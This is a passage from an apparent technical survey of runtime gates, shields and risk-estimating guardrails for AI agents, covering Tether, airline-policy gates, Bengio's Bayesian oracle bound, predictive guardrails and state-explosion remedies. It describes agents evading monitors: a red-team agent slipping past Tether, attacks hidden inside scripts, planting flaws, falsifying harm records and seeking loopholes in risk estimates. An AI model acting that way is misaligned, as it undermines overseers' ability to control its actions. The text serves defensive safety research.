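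For example, a shield can let an agent upload a harmless status report to an outside website, but it must block the same upload command after the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report. Tether attaches a secrecy label to every file and passes the label on whenever data moves, so the report becomes confidential as soon as the inventory is copied into it. Passing the inventory through several temporary files doesn't evade the block, because each file inherits the label.

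Tether thus observes immediate consequences instead of predicting them, and it learns nothing from data. It contains a small hand-written model that specifies how 11 kinds of action change the labels. Sistla and colleagues used this model to prove seven properties of their rules for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. The proofs are about the 11 abstract actions, so they hold in practice only if the software translates real commands into those actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with random programs and with an AI agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as they repaired the gaps it found. For example, the system had failed to track hard links, which give one file several names.

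Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7 per cent of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6 per cent of the same attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7 per cent. When they gave Auto Mode Tether's rules, its false-alarm rate fell to 3.5 per cent, but it caught slightly fewer attacks. It consistently missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

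The comparison favours Tether because the 344 attacks are only those in which it could observe and represent everything the agent did. Tether can't yet follow what happens inside background processes and databases, though it can block access to both. Sistla and colleagues also count 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other as beyond any formal monitor, because judging them requires understanding the content. For example, an agent that plants a flaw in a file it has permission to edit doesn't break any rule about where data may go.

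A gate can check only the actions that pass through it, whatever rules or model it uses.

### When blocking helps the agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case in which a gate made an agent more useful, although one would expect it to make the agent safer but less useful. They studied a simulated airline service desk whose booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one that airline policy forbids. When the agent cancels a ticket it shouldn't, the software reports no error, and the agent treats the task as done. These silent mistakes made up 78 per cent of the failures they observed.

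They added four short programs, called gates, that compare a proposed change with the policy and the current database. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. Repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The estimated chance of completing a task five times out of five rose even more, from 8 to 26 per cent. In one task, the user lies to obtain a cancellation. The agent almost always gave in without the gates but never did with them, because the gate checks the database rather than relying on what the user says.

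Of the 31 additional successes in the first experiment, 25 came in tasks where a gate blocked a call. Success in those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent, while the change in the other tasks was small enough to be due to chance. One gate, which checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, accounted for most of the improvement. In an audit, all 161 of its refusals were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals blocked calls that a correct solution would have made.

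Gates did not help where the software already enforced its own rules. On eight tasks in an online shop that did so, the success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent. The drop could be due to chance, but Reddy and colleagues attribute it mainly to a bug in a gate. On a general benchmark of tool use, the gate they tested never blocked anything. Sankar and colleagues also found no significant change in task success when the agent received explanations for their gate's refusals.

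The airline result may hold for stronger models too. GPT-5.2's score rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent with the same gates, but Reddy and colleagues treat this as suggestive because they didn't repeat the experiment. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

The outcome depends heavily on what the agent does after a refusal. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. In other tasks, the model found a permitted way to finish, perhaps because the gate reported which rule the model had broken. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a refusal without a reason would have worked as well.

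## An alternative: estimate the risk of each action without a finite abstraction

Gates for tool calls still need an engineer to pick the predicates and list what each call could lead to. Some researchers propose a gatekeeper that requires neither step. It is a predictor that takes a description of the situation and a proposed action, estimates the probability of harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Because it doesn't use a table of states, it can evaluate any action that someone can describe, such as an email or a shell script.

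*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of this approach. It keeps the world model, specification and verifier of the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio also co-wrote, but its world model is a collection of competing theories, and the verifier has to account for uncertainty about which is true.

### A cautious bound over many theories

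A *theory* here is an account of how observations come about, precise enough to give a probability to any sequence of them. Each theory starts with a *prior*, a weight for how plausible it is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to what actually happened, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*:

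P(i | data) = P(i) · Pᵢ(data) / Σⱼ P(j) · Pⱼ(data)

Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The simplest risk estimate averages these probabilities, weighted by the posterior, but this can underestimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, the vote may approve a harmful action. A committee that always adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate can't underestimate the risk. But a large enough collection of theories will always include one that predicts disaster, so the gatekeeper has to leave out the implausible ones.

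Their rule ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk is the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives. Suppose the designer accepts a chance δ that the method fails, and sets α below δ times the prior of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every proposed action:

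P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over kept theories i of P(harm | theory i)

The proof works because data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. A gatekeeper that discards a theory only when its weight falls below that level will therefore probably never discard the true one.

For example, an office agent might propose to delete an old folder. Three theories started with equal priors of one third, and the evidence so far has favoured the first:

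| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the folder | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| People sometimes use it, but there is a backup | 6% | 1% | 0.06% |
| The monthly payroll needs it, and there is no backup | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |

The average risk is 2.55 per cent, so a gatekeeper with a threshold of 5 per cent would allow the deletion. For the cautious bound, if δ is 10 per cent, α must be below 3.3 per cent, and the designer might choose 3 per cent. All three theories then pass, including the payroll theory, which has a probability of only 4 per cent. The bound is therefore 60 per cent, and the gatekeeper blocks the deletion.

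The deletion would usually have done no harm, since 96 per cent of the weight is on theories that make it nearly safe. Raising α to 5 per cent would exclude the payroll theory and lower the bound to 1 per cent, but the theorem would then guarantee the bound with a probability of just under 85 per cent instead of 90. It would be better to check what the payroll program reads, so a gatekeeper like this is most useful when the agent can gather evidence before it acts.

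Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations drawn from one fixed source. The gatekeeper selects the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, which is again the payroll theory here. With enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

### What the bound assumes

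The cautious bound doesn't need the Markov assumption, because a theory can use the whole history. This is an advantage over Baheri and Wei's certificates, which fail if the chosen predicates omit something relevant. The bound also doesn't require the observations to be independent.

But the true theory must be in the collection. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories in the collection are that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time and that it lands tails 70 per cent of the time. The weight will swing between them forever, and each will at times have almost all of it. If heads is the harmful outcome, the gatekeeper will sometimes keep only the second theory and put the risk at 30 per cent when it is really 50.

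A larger collection of theories is more likely to contain the true one, but it also makes the gatekeeper more cautious. With a million equally plausible theories and a δ of 5 per cent, α must be below one in 20 million. The gatekeeper would then keep almost every theory that the data have not practically ruled out, and a single one that overestimates the risk of an action would be enough to block it. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

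Nobody can compute exact posteriors over realistic theories of the world, so Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to approximate them. The theorem doesn't cover the resulting errors. Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct for these errors, and how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The second problem, which the paper leaves open, is the one critics raised about optimisation finding a model's errors.

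The developer doesn't have to write a formal safety rule, since the theories can include different interpretations of harm. But the data must still carry information about harm, and someone has to keep the records accurate. Under one theory, the harm signal marks harm that occurred, and under another, it marks harm that somebody recorded. Both theories fit the data equally well while the records are correct. If an agent falsifies the records, the new data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, though, the gatekeeper will probably still be considering both theories when the agent first tries to tamper with the records, and it can block that attempt if tampering itself counts as harm.

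### A gambling machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has a known set of features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls for each guardrail.

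When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes doing better on deaths or rewards and sometimes worse. With the averaging guardrail, the agent never died at strict thresholds.

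The cautious bound therefore showed no clear advantage in this test, but the test favoured the average. The program drew the hidden lists from the guardrails' prior, so the average was well calibrated. Caution should matter more when the prior is wrong, as it would be for a real-world gatekeeper.

The experiment also included a guardrail that knew the hidden list. It still let the agent die often when it allowed a risk of 10 per cent per pull because, as with probabilistic shields, a threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. Over 25 such pulls, the chance of an explosion is 93 per cent. Keeping the risk of a whole episode below 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.2 per cent per pull.

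### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and others proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI will first monitor other companies' agents and block actions whose estimated risk is too high. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. The Canadian and German governments have committed C$300 million to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

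A predictor with hidden aims would be a dangerous gatekeeper because it could approve only the actions that served those aims. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a suitable training method would make hidden aims very unlikely. Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Before training, another program relabels the data to separate claims from facts. For example, a forum post that calls a drug safe becomes "this user wrote that the drug is safe", and the Predictor must estimate the probability that the drug is safe. The training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it has no incentive to steer events.

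The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. It blocks an action if

log-odds(harm if the agent acts) − log-odds(harm if it does not) > α

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and α is now the threshold for blocking. This avoids blaming an action for harm that would have happened anyway. But it also tolerates larger increases where the danger is already high. A threshold that just permits an action raising the risk from 1 to 3 per cent would also permit one that raises it from 20 to 43 per cent.

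The Predictor approximates the posterior probability, which is the average over theories, and leaves a margin for approximation error. In the folder example, relying on that average allowed the deletion. The 2026 design is easier to compute than the 2024 bound, but it loses the protection of using the most pessimistic plausible theory.

The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

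P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because a Predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating risk in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They expect *C* to be modest because training doesn't reward such coordination. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the dangerous share after training would be at most one in a million. But the theorem doesn't give values for *R* or *C*, and the argument that both are small is largely informal.

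This argument usefully addresses one worry about predictors, but a gatekeeper can fail in other ways. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or questions that an adversary designs to fool the Predictor. Because it measures danger by the posterior, it also gives no protection from a hazard that the data don't reveal. Even honest, uncoordinated mistakes would be enough for an agent that searches for them to get a dangerous action past the gatekeeper. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states the main exclusions and says that the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

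TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail has to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. If he is right, each new generation of agents might require a better Predictor, whereas a classical shield's proof holds for any agent.

### Language models that foresee consequences

Some existing guardrails take a simpler approach and use a language model as the world model. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. It predicts the risks of a proposed action under a written safety policy, and can have the agent revise the action or the whole plan. In its tests, *SafePred* recognised long-term risks better than filters that consider only the present situation. Its failures came from weak reasoning or gaps in the policy. *SeerGuard* (2026) protects agents that operate a phone. It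 screens the user's instruction, then predicts in words what each action will lead to.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with four agents on a benchmark of digital office work and another of simulated household tasks. In the strictest setting, a gate checked each eligible action against the prediction and sent blocked actions back for revision. By default, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

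| Agent | Office safety score, without and with gate | Office task completion, without and with gate | Household tasks confirmed done safely, without and with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

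In office work, the gate raised the safety scores of all four agents but used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process). In household tasks, it helped only one agent and used about three times as many tokens.

Offering the predictions only as advice had less effect. The office safety score fell for two agents and rose for the other two. The agents requested a prediction in only 25 to 47 per cent of office runs, and GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one in the household tasks.

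Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions directly, using seven models and recorded runs. Overall accuracy was often fairly high, but the models missed many of the risky actions. Both can be true because most actions are harmless. If five actions in a hundred are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95 per cent accurate but misses every risky one. Several models became much worse at spotting risks beyond the first step, which is where a predictive guardrail should have the advantage over a simple filter.

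One test replaced the predictions with bad ones. When Qwen3.5-27B received irrelevant text instead, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. With fully inverted predictions, the safety score was 90.1 and task completion only 13.7. An agent that gets little done breaks few rules, so some of the gate's improvement in office safety may have come from hindering the agent rather than from accurate predictions.

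Better information about the next step didn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues ran each candidate action in a separate sandbox and gave Qwen3.5-27B's gate the observed result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because the agent could still break the rules later in the run.

None of the four agents was its maker's strongest model, and a better predictor might miss fewer risks. These guardrails also lack the weighted set of rival theories that gives the Bayesian oracle its bound. They rely on a model's judgement of what will happen, so even a very accurate guardrail would have test results to support it but no proven bound.

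### ARIA accepts estimates as well as bounds

A predictor can estimate the risk of actions that no engineer has listed, but its output is harder to verify than a shield's table. Researchers usually check a neural network's probabilities by comparing many of them with what happened, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Confirming that actions rated at one in a million are that safe would take millions of trials.

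Dalrymple nevertheless moved partway towards this position in a revised version of ARIA's founding thesis. The original machine-learning strand sought sound upper bounds on risk. The revision also accepts estimates that only approach the right answer as computation increases, provided that the method includes adversarial training. On the ten-level scale for verifiers, it accepts levels 7 to 9. Level 9 produces a sound bound with a certificate, and level 8 produces an estimate with a known bound on its error after a finite computation. Level 7, which has no such error bound and relies on a search for the worst case, falls below what Dalrymple and colleagues had required for a strong guarantee.

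The revised thesis also explores a substitute for the missing certificate. The AI would estimate a risk by random sampling, using a procedure that provably converges on the right answer, and keep a complete record. A simple program could then check that every step followed the procedure and that the random numbers came from a public source, which would catch an AI that faked the calculation. But a gatekeeper has to stop after a finite time, and if the procedure is correct only in the limit, the record can't show that the AI ran it for long enough. In 2025, ARIA cancelled the strand that included the work on these estimates.

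## Can the abstraction stay small enough to compute?

A shield that comes with a proof needs a finite abstraction, but even a finite abstraction can be far too large to compute. Each variable added to a model multiplies the number of states, so the total grows exponentially with the number of variables. This problem, called *state explosion*, limited model checking long before anyone built a shield.

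If an engineer divides the range of each of *d* variables into *k* intervals, the grid has *k*ᵈ cells. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. Reed and Lahijanian's satellite shield tracks six variables but has only 51,450 cells, or about six intervals per variable. Halving the cell width along every dimension would multiply the number of cells by 64. If the building time grew in proportion, it would rise from 17 hours to 45 days, and a grid with 100 intervals per variable would take about 38,000 years.

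Each predicate has only two values, but a useful agent may need many predicates. Twenty give about a million states, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. If an agent handles ten files and the shield must track whether each one is confidential and whether the agent has changed it, that already takes twenty predicates.

The number rises again when the shield can't observe everything. If it observes only fifteen of the twenty predicates, the other five can combine in 32 ways, and the shield has to track which of these are still possible. That makes 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets of possibilities for each combination of visible predicates, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in all. Most of them would never occur, but the synthesis has to determine which ones can.

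Actions need an abstraction too. The satellite had 35 actions, whereas a language model that writes a command of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different commands. An engineer has to sort these into types, as Baheri and Wei do with tool calls. Each yes-or-no distinction about a call's arguments doubles the number of types, so six tools with five distinctions each give 192 types. The sorting is sound only if the outcomes listed for each type include every outcome that a command of that type can have, which is hard to ensure for a type as broad as "run this script".

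An engineer can always make an abstraction small. The smallest abstraction has a single safe state, from which any action might lead to harm. It is sound because it rules out no possible outcome, but its shield blocks every action. The practical limit therefore depends on how many distinctions the abstraction needs for its shield to permit useful work.

### Solving the game is the easy part

Once the abstraction exists, finding the safe states takes comparatively little computation. When the elimination algorithm removes a state, it only has to recheck the states that can lead there. With careful bookkeeping it handles each transition once, so a game twice as large takes about twice as long. For the satellite, building the abstraction took far longer than computing the shield from it.

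Rules that depend on past events make the game larger, because each one adds an automaton and the synthesis has to cover every combination of the automata's states. Ten rules with three states each have 59,049 combinations, which would turn a million abstract states into 59 billion. A rule such as "never delete the logs" adds almost nothing, because the only thing to remember is whether the agent has already broken it.

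Complicated formulas are worse. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from linear temporal logic, the most common notation for such rules, can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) grows from 65,536 when *n* is 4 to about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ when *n* is 6. Engineers can often avoid these worst cases by writing many short rules instead of a few intricate ones about the order of events.

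### How many logs it takes

A shield learned from data has another cost. Baheri and Wei's formula for the error radius β can be rearranged to give the number of recorded outcomes that each pair of state and action needs:

n₀ = (2 / β²) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ )

Here *k* is the number of states that could come next, *R* is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. The table below assumes four possible next states, a δ of 5 per cent and a radius of 0.05, so each probability can be wrong by up to 2.5 percentage points.

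| Model | Pairs | Outcomes per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei's file system | 96 | 8,200 | 780,000 |
| 20 predicates, 10 actions | 10 million | 17,400 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 50 predicates, 10 actions | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 34,100 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |

The number needed per pair rises slowly because *R* appears only inside a logarithm. Nearly all the growth in the total comes from having more pairs.

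A company with a million agents, each making a thousand calls a day, would log the number of calls in the middle row in about six months. But agents repeat common actions and seldom reach unusual combinations, so many pairs would still lack data. With a radius of 0.05, the certified risk for a ten-step task could also exceed the true worst-case risk by up to 50 percentage points under Baheri and Wei's bound. Reducing that to 5 points would take a hundred times as much data. The gap is often smaller than the bound. For one fixed shield on their 7×7 grid, the certified risk fell from 18.9 per cent with 3,000 logged episodes to 2.3 per cent with 120,000, and the true risk was 0.9 per cent.

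Not every pair needs data, either. The certificate depends only on pairs that a shielded agent can reach from its starting state, and missing data make the certificate stricter but not invalid. This works well for an agent that repeats one job. An agent with varied tasks would keep reaching pairs with too little data, and the shield would have to block many of its calls.

The formula also depends on knowing which few states can follow each call. If the engineer couldn't rule out any of the million states, every pair would need about 550 million outcomes. Keeping the list to four states requires knowing the right four for each of ten million pairs. That is too many lists to write by hand, so a program would have to generate them from general rules, such as "reading a file never changes a permission". Writing those rules amounts to building a world model by hand, which is the work that learning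 from logs was supposed to reduce.

### Fewer variables and better coordinates

The simplest way to shrink the abstraction is to drop every variable that doesn't affect safety. Pranger and Könighofer recommend this and note that it can make the model much smaller. They also say that it takes considerable expertise, because which variables can be dropped depends on the problem. Their software builds the reduced model automatically, but only for a family of grid-world games.

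Another remedy is to keep the variables but express them in different coordinates. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles the origin forever and must not touch a disc in the middle. Any point that starts outside the disc is safe. But on a grid of 16 square cells, the elimination algorithm removes every cell, because each contains some point whose path leads to a cell already removed.

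The difficulty disappears if the grid uses the angle and the distance from the centre instead. The point's distance never changes, so a cell outside the disc leads only to cells at the same distance, and the algorithm removes nothing. To find where a cell leads, the program converts it to the original coordinates, applies the model, and converts the result back to angle and distance. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is still sound. In three case studies, their method outperformed the ordinary grid by several orders of magnitude.

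*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that supports the same technique. For a bouncing ball, it replaces height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. The tool took five seconds to compute a shield with 1,300 cells, and it can merge these into 79 regions.

Brorholt and colleagues used knowledge of the system to choose the coordinates in two case studies and a heuristic search in the third. Good coordinates are easiest to find when some quantity stays constant or changes slowly, as many do in physics. They mainly reduce the number of cells per variable, so they help little with predicates, which already have only two values. Even with five cells each, fifty variables would give about 10³⁵ states.

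A similar trick works in software when a rule treats many things alike. If an agent may have at most three unapproved changes at a time, the shield can count them with only five states (none, one, two, three, too many) instead of a separate predicate for every file. This saving disappears once the rule depends on which files the agent changed.

### One shield for each part

The size of an abstraction grows exponentially with the number of variables, and splitting the model into parts avoids this growth. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this approach to groups of agents, using the contracts between components that the guaranteed-safe AI proposals also rely on. In a convoy of cars, for example, each car's shield could assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than a stated limit and guarantee to the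 car behind that its own car won't either.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work out in general terms when separate proofs add up to a proof about the whole. Suppose a component in state *s* receives an input *i*, moves to a new state *u(s, i)* and shows the output *v(s)* to the other components. Its contract requires two things:

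safe(s) and assumption(i) ⇒ safe(u(s, i))

safe(s) ⇒ guarantee(v(s))

The components must also be connected so that their guarantees, together with the assumptions about the whole system's surroundings, imply every component's assumption. Then, if all the components start in safe states, their outputs meet the guarantees, so their inputs meet the assumptions, and their next states are therefore safe too. This works even when two components depend on each other, because each output depends only on the present state, so no guarantee has to rely on itself.

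Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to any detailed system that the model faithfully simplifies. Their results cover random and continuous systems as well as simple machines. The paper is purely mathematical, and they leave practical software to future work.

Repetition within a system can reduce the work further. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) proves that components in structurally equivalent positions can share a certificate, so a program needs to check only one component from each class. A network of a thousand interchangeable machines might need only a few checks.

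Splitting doesn't always help, however. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a map into regions and gives each its own shield. When the agent might be in either of two regions, it may take only actions that both shields allow. In one small example, splitting the map reduced the number of states from 37 to 26 but increased the computing time from one second to two. The two shields could also have no allowed action in common, which would leave the agent stuck even though each shield alone always offers a safe action.

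For an office agent, the natural components are programs such as a file store, a payment service and an email client. A contract between the file store and the payment service is easy to write, because a program can check that a payment stays below a limit. A contract for email is much harder to write, because no simple condition on the text can guarantee what the recipient will do.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

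*Online shielding* avoids building the shield as a complete table. While the agent runs, it examines only the states the agent could reach from its current state within the next few steps. Brorholt and colleagues suggest computing their own shields on the fly as a possible extension.

The amount of computation depends on how far ahead the shield looks. With ten actions and four outcomes for each, there are 40 continuations after one step, 64,000 after three, about 100 million after five and 10¹⁶ after ten. Many of these end in the same state, so a program can merge them, but the number still grows steeply. However, a language-model agent may take seconds to choose its next call, which leaves more time for the check than there is when shielding a car's controller.

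A shield that checks only five steps ahead can also detect a cliff too late if the car needs eight steps to stop. The path it checks must therefore end in a state already known to be safe, such as one from which a backup controller can recover.

Shields are sometimes much easier to compute for agents that make tool calls than for cars. Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can always halt and that halting is always harmless. If so, every state that isn't already unsafe has a safe action, and the elimination algorithm would never remove anything. A shield that tolerates no risk therefore doesn't need to look ahead. It only has to block calls that could cause harm immediately, which it can do by examining the current state alone, even if there are 10¹⁵ others.

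Looking ahead still helps keep the agent out of situations where it can only halt. It is also necessary when the specification allows some total risk over the task, because the shield then has to account for the risk the remaining steps might add. But for a strict rule with a safe way to stop, state explosion is largely avoidable, and the difficulty is predicting what the next call will do.

### Formulas in place of lists

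Many states differ only in ways that a single formula can summarise. Suppose an agent may not pay out more than its account holds, and both the balance and the payment can be any amount up to £10,000. There are about 10¹² combinations if amounts are counted in pennies, but applying the rule only requires checking whether the payment exceeds the balance, which is a yes-or-no question.

Pranger and Könighofer point to work that builds shields from such formulas, written in *LTL modulo theories*, which extends linear temporal logic with statements about data, such as comparisons between numbers. The synthesis replaces each comparison with a yes-or-no variable, works out which combinations of answers are possible, and solves the resulting finite game. The shield can then handle infinitely many values without listing them.

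This suits much of what a software agent does, since amounts, dates, file sizes and account numbers all have precise rules. But each additional comparison can double the number of combinations, so fifty independent comparisons again give about 10¹⁵. A program must also work out which answers to the comparisons can be true together. Such programs exist for ordinary arithmetic, but not for questions such as whether an email is misleading.

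### Learned certificates

ARIA has also moved away from tables. In the programme's second thesis, Ammann writes that systems with neural controllers have state spaces "too large" for the older techniques. He calls *neural certificates* a promising alternative. A neural certificate is a small network that assigns a number to every state. If the numbers satisfy certain conditions, the system has the desired property.

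For a shield, such a network *V* and a limit *c* could define the safe set with a formula instead of a list:

W = { s : V(s) ≤ c }

A checker would have to confirm that this set meets the same conditions as a classical shield's table. At run time, the shield would compute *V* for each state an action could lead to and block the action if any value exceeded *c*. A network with a few hundred weights might replace a table with a trillion rows.

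*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that learned certificates can cope with very large state spaces. It deals with digital circuits, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of bits, so a single 64-bit register has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. ARIA partly funded the work.

They proved that certain events keep happening, such as a buffer becoming full. This isn't a safety property, so a shield couldn't enforce it, but the certificate works in a similar way. In their example, a counter climbs from 0 to 7, at which point the buffer is full. The certificate's value falls by one at every step while the buffer isn't full. Since the value can't fall forever, the buffer must eventually fill up.

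To find a certificate, the method trains a network with hidden layers of only eight and five neurons on random runs of the circuit. A solver then searches the circuit's entire behaviour for a step that breaks the certificate's rules. If it finds one, that step becomes new training data. If it proves there is none, the certificate holds for every state, including those not seen in training.

The researchers gave each tool up to five hours for each of 194 tasks, based on ten common circuit designs. Their method completed 180, the best commercial tool 156, and two leading academic tools 117 and 57. The researchers' method failed on all ten tasks from one design, a display controller, because training got stuck. With a different network structure, it solved nine of those ten but did much worse on the other designs.

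Training usually took less than five minutes, and in 97 per cent of the tasks it was faster than the solver's check. This complicates the argument that checking a certificate takes less computation than finding one. Checking was easier than solving the original problem from scratch. But because it was still the slowest part of the procedure, an AI that proposes certificates faster would save little time unless the solvers also improved.

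The solver also had the circuit's exact description. A certificate for a learned world model would need a description of the model, including the model's error bounds, that a solver can analyse. Giacobbe and colleagues had to keep their networks tiny, and a neural network that predicts the effects of an office agent's actions would be far larger.

### Certificates when outcomes are random

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a suitable certificate for systems with random disturbances and tested it on three control tasks. The certificate's value is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in every unsafe state, and it falls on average with every step until the system reaches its goal. The value therefore has at most a 1/λ chance of ever reaching λ. If λ is 100, the risk of entering an unsafe state is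 at most 1 per cent.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) improves this bound by using the fact that the value can't jump from 1 to λ in a single step. With figures typical of the paper's test, the bound falls from 1 per cent to 0.13 per cent. The paper also joins several certificates to cover longer tasks.

Their test used a robot that must cross nine rooms without touching the walls while random noise disturbs its movements. The state has only two variables, which give the robot's position. The earlier method could not certify a controller for the whole journey, so they split it into moves between rooms, allowed four hours for each, and found a route with three certified stages. The guarantees for these stages were 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, which multiply to only 33.0 per cent for the whole route.

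The true success rate may be much higher, since none of the plotted journeys touched a wall. But multiplying the guarantees for each stage is a serious problem for long tasks. A 95 per cent guarantee over twenty stages would require about 99.7 per cent at each stage. These certificates also apply to only one trained controller, unlike a shield's proof.

The method also assumes that the designer knows the dynamics and that they are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that a small change in the state or action can change the result only by a proportionate amount. Commands don't behave like this, since one extra space in a delete command can change its target from a temporary folder to the entire disk.

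Continuity lets a checker test a limited number of points and draw conclusions about everything in between, but the points may have to be very close together. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) criticises existing methods that learn from data for relying on such dense grids, which bring back the computational burden that certificates were meant to avoid.

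Their own method uses *monotone* components, in which a higher starting value never leads to a lower result. For example, if the valves stay the same, more water in a tank now means at least as much water later. The results for every state in a box therefore lie between the results for its lowest and highest corners. With twenty variables, the method tests only these two corners out of about a million.

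Permissions can often be ordered from fewer to more, though most of an agent's work has no such order. An agent with more permissions can usually do everything it could do with fewer, so a proof that it is safe with the largest set also covers every smaller one. This could save a great deal of computation in a shield for access rights, but it wouldn't help with checking what the agent writes.

### Structure by design

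Whether these remedies work depends heavily on the agent's tools. For example, an accounting agent might only be able to look up invoices, propose payments and ask for approval. Its shield can represent amounts with formulas, count the payments awaiting approval and use a separate contract for each service. If the agent can stop safely at any point, the shield can check one call at a time. Such a shield could probably cover thousands of accounts without listing their joint states.

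If the same agent has a command line and an internet connection, none of the remedies reduces the number of things a program might do unless somebody can describe its effects in a simpler form. Sometimes this is possible, because a verifier can examine the particular script the agent has written without considering all possible scripts in advance. But examining the script doesn't cover the remote services and people it may reach.

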